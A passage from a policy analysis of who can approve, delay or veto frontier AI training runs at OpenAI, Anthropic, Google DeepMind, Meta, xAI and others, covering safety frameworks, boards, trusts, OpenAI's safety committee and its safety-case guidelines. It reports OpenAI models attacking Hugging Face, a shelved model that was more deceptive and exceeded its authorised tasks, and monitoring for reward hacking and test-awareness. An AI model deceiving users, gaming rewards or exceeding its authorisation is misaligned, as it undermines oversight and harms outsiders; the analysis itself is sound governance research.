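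Amazon promised only to withhold deployment. If a model crossed a threshold, Amazon's evaluators had to report it to the senior vice-president whose team was developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. xAI's policy of August 2025 tied several of its limits to scores on particular tests, which makes them easier to check than most, but the limits applied to deployed systems. xAI planned to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

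In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, published a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and developers are meant to suspend development, deployment or both for a model in the red zone. The framework is a proposal for developers in general, so it is weaker evidence of who could stop a training run at the laboratory itself.

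| Rules | What triggers a decision | Who recommends, decides and learns of it | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months | Experts draft; chief executive and RSO decide; board and LTBT learn afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | RSO approves "relevant" development decisions; no required report before a run |
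| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A planned deployment, or a forecast or finding of severe risk during development | SAG recommends; chief executive or designee decides; SSC can review; board can reverse | Security controls at High; safeguards or a halt at Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Mainly deployment | SAG advises; decision chain as in the Preparedness Framework; SSC and Irish board see material changes to the rules | Mentions approval of "continued development"; no stated halt |
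| Google DeepMind (2025) | Test results near a critical capability level | Staff propose a response plan; internal councils approve it | Mainly release and some internal use; the 2024 text included a possible hold on development |
| Meta (2025) | A finding that a model could enable a catastrophe | Researchers advise; senior decision-makers review | Stop development if Meta can't reduce a critical risk |
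| Microsoft (2025) | Signs of a dangerous capability | Responsible executives or delegates decide on deployment | Pause development if Microsoft can't mitigate the risk |
| Amazon (2025) | A model crosses a critical threshold | Evaluators report to senior leaders, including the head of the model team | Aimed at deployment |
| xAI (2025) | Test scores and other signs of risk | Planned "risk owners" handle particular dangers | Aimed at deployed systems |
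| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025, proposal) | A model enters the yellow or red zone | Left to each developer that adopts it | Suspend development, deployment or both in the red zone |

### Do these rules put a gate on training?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's written rules dependably require approval from someone with the power to refuse before a training run begins. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might have that power, depending on how the officer interprets one adjective in the company's rules. OpenAI has a rule that can halt development, but it applies only at the highest level of danger, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether OpenAI has satisfied it.

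The companies have reasons for leaving so much open. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous, or which protections will be enough. Its experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this. In February 2026 it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic also fears that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

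Strict rules can also discourage a company from acknowledging risks. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic can now call a risk high without automatically having to stop its own work.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it needed tests it could repeat often. This is a fair objection to any requirement that applies only to the largest training runs, because a dangerous ability might come from a smaller one.

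Critics reply that flexible rules are hard to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argues that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The case of Astra supports this criticism, because OpenAI's standard for a Critical model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives outsiders no figure to compare with what the company did.

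Anthropic's first policy was easier to check because it required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. The delay probably did no harm, but anyone could confirm it by checking the dates, whereas nobody could show in the same way that a "strong argument" for safety had fallen slightly short.

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. Even so, they came to view the new policy fairly positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, which let it lower its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise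 it wouldn't keep.

The companies' arguments are good reasons to stay flexible about tests and safeguards, but much weaker reasons not to specify who must sign. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could, with relatively little burden, require the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. A company could do the same for training by requiring the RSO, or someone in a similar post, to approve every run above a set amount of training compute. Nobody would have to predict exactly what the model will be able to do. A company that wanted to go ahead would lose perhaps a few days, so the fear of falling behind competitors is a very weak argument against requiring a signature.

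Under such a rule, the officer would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet, so the approval could become a formality. The rule would also be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where a company can keep extending a run or split it into smaller ones. But at least for pre-training, it would record which officer approved the start and when.

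## What power do boards, trusts and controlling owners have over training?

The written rules leave most training decisions to the chief executive. A company's board of directors can overrule the chief executive on anything, including a training run, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board directs the company's business. In practice, directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest spending, and ask for information. A director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job.

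These powers rarely extend to individual training runs. Most boards meet only a few times a year. A four-month pre-training run would overlap with at least one quarterly meeting, but a three-week RL run could start and finish between two. Approving the budget gives directors little more control over individual runs, because they approve chips in bulk. A run that cost as much as GPT-4.5's, roughly $390 million, would be about 4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Once the board has approved the chips, managers have no financial reason to consult it about each use of them.

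Directors have a right to information, but it is only useful if they know what to ask for, and they mostly hear about planned runs from the managers who want to carry them out. The board's strongest power is dismissing the chief executive, but directors would have to consider a run dangerous enough to justify that. Even then, the dismissal might not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

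A board could give itself a more precise power over training by resolving that no run above a certain size may start without its consent. OpenAI has the closest thing to such a rule, in large part because of two state attorneys general.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the stock. Ebrahim (2026), who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, points out that the board of a public benefit corporation normally decides for itself how to weigh these interests.

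The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization and agreed not to object in return for commitments from the company. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice announced nearly identical terms the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

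The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. Its board alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that this power isn't exclusive to the Foundation. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, such as changing its mission, selling major assets or creating new shares that can vote on directors. The six don't include starting a training run or buying computing power.

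Another commitment requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. A director could not lawfully vote to continue a training run that seemed unsafe on the grounds that stopping it would cost investors money.

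Ebrahim doubts that the rule will achieve much. He argued in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission doesn't explicitly mention it. A director who wants to go ahead with training can also argue that humanity will benefit if OpenAI reaches AGI before a less careful competitor does. The rule allows this argument because it is based only on the mission, yet the argument leads to the same decision as a concern for profit would.

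The mission-only rule also depends on someone classing a decision as a safety or security issue. An order for chips looks like ordinary business, and if OpenAI treats it that way, directors may consider investors' interests as usual. The decision to commit computing power may therefore fall outside the rule. Some directors also have interests of their own. About two months after signing the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026.

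### Does the safety committee's power cover training?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was much less independent when it began in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the four directors leading it, and its chair, Bret Taylor, also chaired the full board. In September 2024 the board made the committee responsible for overseeing safety and security. Under the 2025 agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

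The committee's best-known power is over releases. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). He also described the committee's power to stop things as a power over releases.

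Under a less well-known paragraph, the SSC also oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development includes training. The company and the Foundation agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. This is stronger than the power of review that OpenAI describes in its Preparedness Framework, because the company would need the committee's approval before acting.

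Whether the committee must approve a training run depends on what counts as an action relating to safety and security. On a broad reading, this clearly includes starting to train a model that might be able to attack well-defended computer systems. On a narrow reading, the committee approves "processes and practices", such as the rules for isolating models during training, and management decides on individual runs. The memorandum somewhat supports the narrow reading. It describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and what is known about that practice concerns releases.

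Even the narrow reading would give the committee some influence over training. It could refuse to approve the security arrangements for a type of run, and no run of that type could then start until OpenAI had improved them. But it would have to act in advance, and on types of run rather than individual runs. If the committee learned of a worrying run only the day before it was due to start, it might have no clear right to stop it.

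The contract would probably show what approval rights the committee has in practice. OpenAI must give it to California's attorney general but hasn't published it, and Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September that the public therefore doesn't know what those rights are. The coalition also asked OpenAI to confirm that the rights will remain in force after its planned share sale.

### What the committee has done

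The best evidence of how the committee behaves is Kolter's sworn testimony of 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

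Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a release. He was under oath and in a position to know, and Not For Private Gain, which called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", still rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. The testimony is weaker evidence that the committee can veto a release. The committee requested delays and the company agreed, so nobody has found out what would happen if Altman refused. The public also doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

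Kolter's words also suggest that the committee usually comes in late, because a "final review" requires a finished model, and by then training is largely over. Nothing in the quoted testimony shows the committee delaying the start of a run or ending one early. Its role in the incidents of summer 2026 is also unclear. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, but did not say whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

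To intervene earlier, the committee would need to follow research as it happens, and it may not have enough people for that. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grant-making and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

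The committee lacks staff even though the Foundation has a legal right to them. OpenAI promised that the company would give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for several engineers to track every large run and report to it directly. Kolter can also attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, but that helps only if managers have told the directors about a run. Some company employees may already do this work for the committee without any announcement, but they would still depend on the company for their pay and promotion.

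The other common objection is that the two boards overlap. At the start of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for instance, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer.

The overlap most weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because nearly everyone voting would be voting on their own seat or a close colleague's. It weakens the SSC's approval right less, provided the committee can use that right without asking the full board. But the full board gave the committee its authority and could presumably change it. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change of that kind, which gives the state time to object.

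### Two commitments due in autumn 2026

OpenAI had committed to finding a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and it did so about six weeks early. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would join its board and the SSC. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so he has now served in both of the best-known attempts to give outsiders authority over an AI company.

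Christiano brings technical knowledge to the committee and has been unusually blunt about the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

The appointment hardly changes the balance of votes on the full board. Nine of its 11 members still sit on both boards. Six votes make a majority, so Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade at least four of the nine. The *OpenAI Report Card* correctly calls this the bare minimum that the agreement required, but one determined expert could make a real difference on the much smaller committee.

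The other commitment was to publish a report, at least once a year, showing the company's progress towards its mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was probably due by late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by 3 September, according to Not For Private Gain, and none seems to have appeared by early December. One may have come out and attracted little notice, or OpenAI may count the year differently. The report needn't mention training, because the memorandum requires only that it "demonstrate" progress and lets the company choose the contents. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had used its powers and how the company told the committee about incidents.

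If OpenAI breaks these commitments, California can take it to court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The agreement doesn't let the state veto a training run, but it does give the state advance notice of some corporate changes and regular meetings with executives.

In November 2026 California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it does business. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and accuses OpenAI of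 deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. If the state wins, a court could impose conditions on training, which the 2025 agreement never clearly did.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic splits control between two groups, according to Fortune's account of its 26 October 2026 filing (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders vote on. People who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market have almost no control.

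The trust has no direct power over a training run. Suppose the trustees hear in one of their regular briefings that Anthropic is about to start a run they consider reckless. They can object and ask the directors to intervene. If the directors refuse, the trustees can choose different ones, who could then order the chief executive to stop, or appoint a new one. Each step takes time, and the trustees would need to find people qualified for the board and willing to confront the management. They might finish while a four-month run was still going, but a short RL run would already be over.

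The trustees could have more effect by acting before a dispute and looking for directors who will insist on approving large training runs. Anthropic's policy already requires the board to approve certain Risk Reports, and a majority of directors could extend that requirement to training. In its early years, though, the trust chose fewer directors than it was entitled to, which suggests the trustees were not in a hurry to use their main power.

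Even directors whom the trust elects must take account of shareholders. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, cited this duty in 2024 to explain why a sudden dismissal like Altman's could not happen at Anthropic, but he probably overstated how much it limits directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interest against investors' money, and a court would be unlikely to overturn a careful decision to halt a dangerous run. The law permits them to put safety first but does not require it, whereas OpenAI's directors must, at least on paper, leave investors' money out of any decision on safety.

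The founders' 50.1% also does little to help them stop a training run, because companies don't put training runs to a shareholder vote. Shareholders vote on mergers, changes to the company's constitution and similar questions. The founders influence training mainly through their jobs. Dario Amodei, one of the seven, is chief executive and decides on the Risk Reports together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The first two RSOs, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were also co-founders.

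The special share protects the founders from other shareholders. Investors could not outvote them if Amodei paused a run for six months and the share price halved, or if he rushed into a run that investors thought dangerous. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do this without losing the vote. The protection ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days.

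The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors has no end date, but Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement. If the founders ever had enough votes to do this without the trustees' agreement, the trustees would keep their power only as long as the founders wanted them to.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and no outside trust or nonprofit has authority over them. The companies' boards and shareholders have the general powers that company law provides, none of which is specific to training or releasing models.

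Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes. Meta warns investors in its annual reports that he can therefore decide the election of directors. The board could in theory order him to stop a training run, or dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors. A determined board might still delay him, or embarrass him publicly by resigning, but it can't count on its decision standing. Meta's 2025 promise to stop developing certain dangerous models therefore depends on Zuckerberg's continued support.

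Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a similar share structure but a longer chain of command. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes and sit on the board, but neither is chief executive. Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind under him. If Page and Brin agreed that a training run should stop, they could almost certainly stop it, probably with an informal request. If they disagreed, neither alone could outvote the other shareholders, and the decision would stay with Pichai and the board.

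The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks. DeepMind therefore has no counterpart to OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's trust, and the councils that review its models are part of the company they advise.

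SpaceX has the shortest chain of authority over training. Elon Musk is its controlling shareholder and chief executive, and has led xAI since he founded it. He can start or stop a training run as chief executive and doesn't need a document that gives him power over training. No other shareholder can outvote him if he uses that power badly. SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and a satellite internet business, so they have less attention to give any one run of the Grok models.

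## Can safety staff stop a training run?

Directors and owners can stop a training run, but they seldom know enough about one to try. The staff who test a model, watch it for misbehaviour and build its safeguards know the most about its dangers. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines under which its safety lead should be able to veto certain runs. Neither OpenAI's earlier rules nor Anthropic's gave a safety official this power so plainly. Nobody has publicly confirmed using the veto.

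### Advice, consultation, delay and veto

Most safety staff can only advise. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Both are unnamed, but The Times saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a recollection. The warnings were about testing, though, and executives may have treated warnings about training runs differently.

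A duty to consult safety staff gives them a little more influence. Managers can still go ahead, but they have to hear the objection first and may have to answer it in writing, so they can't claim later that nobody warned them. OpenAI's leaders don't have to consult their Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

Safety staff can sometimes delay a run because the company needs a document from them first, such as a test report. An employee who doesn't want to accuse the research team of recklessness can say that the tests need another week. This works until a manager waives the requirement or asks somebody else to write the report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't use this tactic because the company bans filibustering.

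Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may be able to veto training even when all the paperwork is finished, but the company's policy is ambiguous.

### OpenAI's guidelines, step by step

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during a pause in training its most capable models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

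The most detailed account of the procedure is a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A shorter one, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), matches it on the main points. Both summarise OpenAI's post in another language, so they are a better guide to the steps than to the exact wording. The steps are:

1. The company prepares a safety case for the run. Presumably the training team writes it, since that team has to answer criticism of it.
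2. Someone on another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the safety lead and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, staff have a set time to acknowledge each high-priority safety alert. If nobody does, the run pauses automatically.
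5. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a security hole, OpenAI activates a plan for pausing every affected run.

The safety case has to explain how the company will keep the run from teaching the model bad habits. People and software check the training data, and AI agents look for practice tasks on which a model could score well by cheating (known as reward hacking). The team also tracks whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response.

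The case must then describe how OpenAI will contain the model. The company wants several layers of security around both the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model runs) and the research systems that host it. Testers keep attacking these defences to find weak points. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in RL runs, tests and internal use. It wants a monitoring system that misses very little known misbehaviour, which would presumably mean more false alarms.

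The leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI should count this in their performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should have access to the safety cases, and auditors should see enough to check whether the claims are true. This access would let the SSC ask questions about a particular run, which it may never have been able to do before, but it wouldn't add a fourth veto.

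After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. Employees could apply to see the raw records. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings once the investigation ends. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. Otherwise a fault could pass from a stopped run into the next one.

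OpenAI's guidelines have some large gaps. OpenAI wrote them for RL, so a company could follow every step and still pre-train a new model without a safety case. OpenAI has a reason to start with RL, which it counts among its riskiest work, but by the time the safety lead reviews an RL run, the model's weights already exist and could be stolen. It is also unclear whether a team needs a safety case to begin RL. 卜 describes the requirement as covering the start or continuation of a run, while OpenAI's opening paragraph mentions only "continuing" one.

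Whether safety staff can stop a run also depends on who picks the dissenter. The reported procedure doesn't require the dissenter to work on safety, so a training lead who is free to choose could pick a friendly colleague from a neighboring team. It is also unclear from the procedure whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, could overrule a veto. Under the Preparedness Framework, he makes or delegates the final decision on safeguards. Unless OpenAI changes that framework, the safety lead can probably stop colleagues from starting a run but may not be able to stop Altman.

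### What had taken effect by November

In September OpenAI said it was putting the recommendations into practice and that they were likely to change. By November it had clearly adopted some of the technical measures, but there is much less evidence about who can refuse a run.

| Part of the guidelines | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety cases | Introduced, according to OpenAI |
| Isolation during training | In force: runs have no internet connection |
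| Stopping a run automatically | In force if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet; unconfirmed for unanswered alerts |
| Dissent by another team | Under way in September; completion unconfirmed |
| Vetoes for the research head or vice president, safety lead and chief scientist | Under way in September; completion unconfirmed |
| Safety in performance reviews | Under way in September; completion unconfirmed |
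| Access for the SSC and auditors | Under way in September; completion unconfirmed |
| A framework that codifies all this | Still an aim in September |

The clearest progress was in tools for stopping work. OpenAI can now halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 9 November the company announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". These tools make a veto easier to enforce, but they don't determine who has one or who may restart the job afterwards.

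OpenAI also said in November that it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety official who objects at either review may keep the model from users, but by then the training is already over.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difference. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. On 28 September, the day OpenAI published the guidelines, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

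Poor alignment results can lead OpenAI to cancel a planned launch, despite the customers and revenue at stake. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled that model's launch, and the cancellation did not reduce the risk of theft or misuse by staff.

The decision is also weak evidence that safety staff can veto even a release. Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it, and perhaps nobody argued for going ahead. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so the people responsible for sales may have wanted to hold it back too. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but that the safety lead considered too dangerous to keep training.

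The veto over training is so far a published intention, and there is no public record of anyone using it. The delays that Zico Kolter described under oath involved the SSC and finished models. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but its leadership ordered that pause, so it was not a veto. Someone may have used a veto privately, or a research leader may have dropped a plan because the safety lead was going to refuse it. The guidelines are also only about two months old.

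### Why give safety staff a veto?

The main argument for letting safety staff stop a training run is that researchers get credit for training a better model and their company gets the revenue, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. On this argument, someone has to be able to refuse a run without hurting their own interests.

When David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company, he said that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little time for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

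Nuclear plants offer a fairly exact precedent. American regulations require the people responsible for quality assurance at a plant to have enough authority and organisational freedom, including independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The rule exists to prevent answers like the one OpenAI's executives gave the two employees, that tests had to proceed to meet a release date. At American airlines, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing a flight, and it can't leave unless both consider it safe.

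These comparisons are imperfect. A dispatcher who grounds a flight can cite a weather forecast and decades of accident reports, and federal law supports the refusal. An AI safety lead has only an employer's guidelines and must judge a model whose abilities will change during the run. Safety leads can therefore be expected to make more mistakes, both stopping safe runs and allowing dangerous ones, but that isn't a good reason to leave the decision to the people with the strongest interest in going ahead.

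Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) describes how an AI company could organise its checks on risk, adapting a model that banks and other large companies use. Research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk, safety and compliance are the second line, and they support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board instead of to management.

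OpenAI's safety lead would belong to the second line. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) is about the third, internal audit. It argues that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. It doesn't propose that auditors veto runs, which would leave them auditing their own decisions. They would check whether the safety lead's veto has any effect in practice, for example by finding out whether any run started before the review was finished, or whether the training team ever changed its plans because of a dissent.

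Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough. An auditor on the company's payroll also faces some of the same pressure as a safety lead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would therefore put independent examiners inside the companies. It is modeled on federal oversight of big financial institutions and nuclear plants, and also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own staff in contractors' factories. It argues that outside researchers now usually arrive after something has gone wrong, when the key decisions have already been made.

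### Why a veto might not work

More vetoes don't necessarily make a company more careful. Suppose a single reviewer, who knows that nobody else will check, stops a dangerous run half the time. If three reviewers were each just as careful and judged independently, the chance that at least one would stop it is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

But people relax when they think others are checking. If each of the three catches the problem only 20% of the time, the chance falls to

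1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%,

which is slightly worse than one careful reviewer. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers would do worse still because they all read the same safety case and would tend to miss the same things. Extra vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, three reviewers together refuse about 14%.

OpenAI's written dissent may help here, since one named person has the job of finding fault. Making the leaders of a run answerable for its safety case should help too, but a leader whose performance review suffers after an incident has a reason to avoid calling something an incident.

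Outsiders also can't tell why a veto goes unused. It may be working as intended, because teams fix problems before the review, or the safety lead may have learned that refusing a run is bad for their career. OpenAI could make these cases easier to tell apart by publishing how many runs its reviewers refused, sent back or approved with conditions, without naming the models.

A safety lead who reports to the chief executive depends for pay, promotion and continued employment on someone who may badly want the run. OpenAI's safety lead may be even less independent. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in a small newsletter, says that OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, a vice president who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. If that is right and still current, the safety lead would be vetoing runs in an organisation led by an executive who helps decide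 which projects get computing power.

Aviation has had this problem too. Some Boeing employees have legal authority, which OpenAI's reviewers don't have, to approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded still said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", according to congressional investigators' 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

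OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, and the news became public within days of the guidelines. This won't have reassured anyone asked to write a dissent. Riley (2026) reported the company's side in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. The three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote an open letter to the SSC and the SAG, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they replied that they had acted within the norms of their jobs. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety-case programme.

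The facts of the dismissals are in dispute, so outsiders can't judge who is right, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) goes too far in treating them as proof of the dangers of self-policing. The letter argues more narrowly that staff will be more cautious about disagreeing if they don't know which conduct could get them fired, and this holds whoever is right about the dismissals. Requiring the SSC's consent before OpenAI could dismiss or demote its safety lead would protect that one person, but the dissenters would still need protection of their own.

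Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases are a reliable basis for such decisions. The paper criticises a scheme in which outside auditors judge whether a company may deploy a model, partly because blocking deployment comes too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid that objection because they apply to training. The other main objection still applies to them, which is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

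The strength of the safety lead's veto depends on how reviewers treat an inconclusive safety case. Such a case stops the run if the training team has to prove that the run is safe, but not if the safety lead has to prove that it is dangerous. The first rule would make the veto very strong, perhaps stronger than OpenAI could tolerate for long. OpenAI's wording suggests this stricter rule, since OpenAI calls for the documentation before training continues, but it hasn't published a standard for how convincing the safety case must be.

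Safety staff have some leverage outside any guideline because they can resign and organise. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" frontier AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that still more researchers would have quit if the company hadn't paused training in August. A research leader may worry more about losing 50 engineers than about overruling one safety lead. But employees can use this leverage only over a run they know about, and it weakens each time the people most willing to object resign.

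## How well can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

Whoever approves or refuses a pre-training run has no model to test and has to rely on forecasts. Researchers are fairly good at forecasting the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, but much worse at forecasting what the finished model will be able to do, especially after reinforcement learning (RL).

### What loss measures

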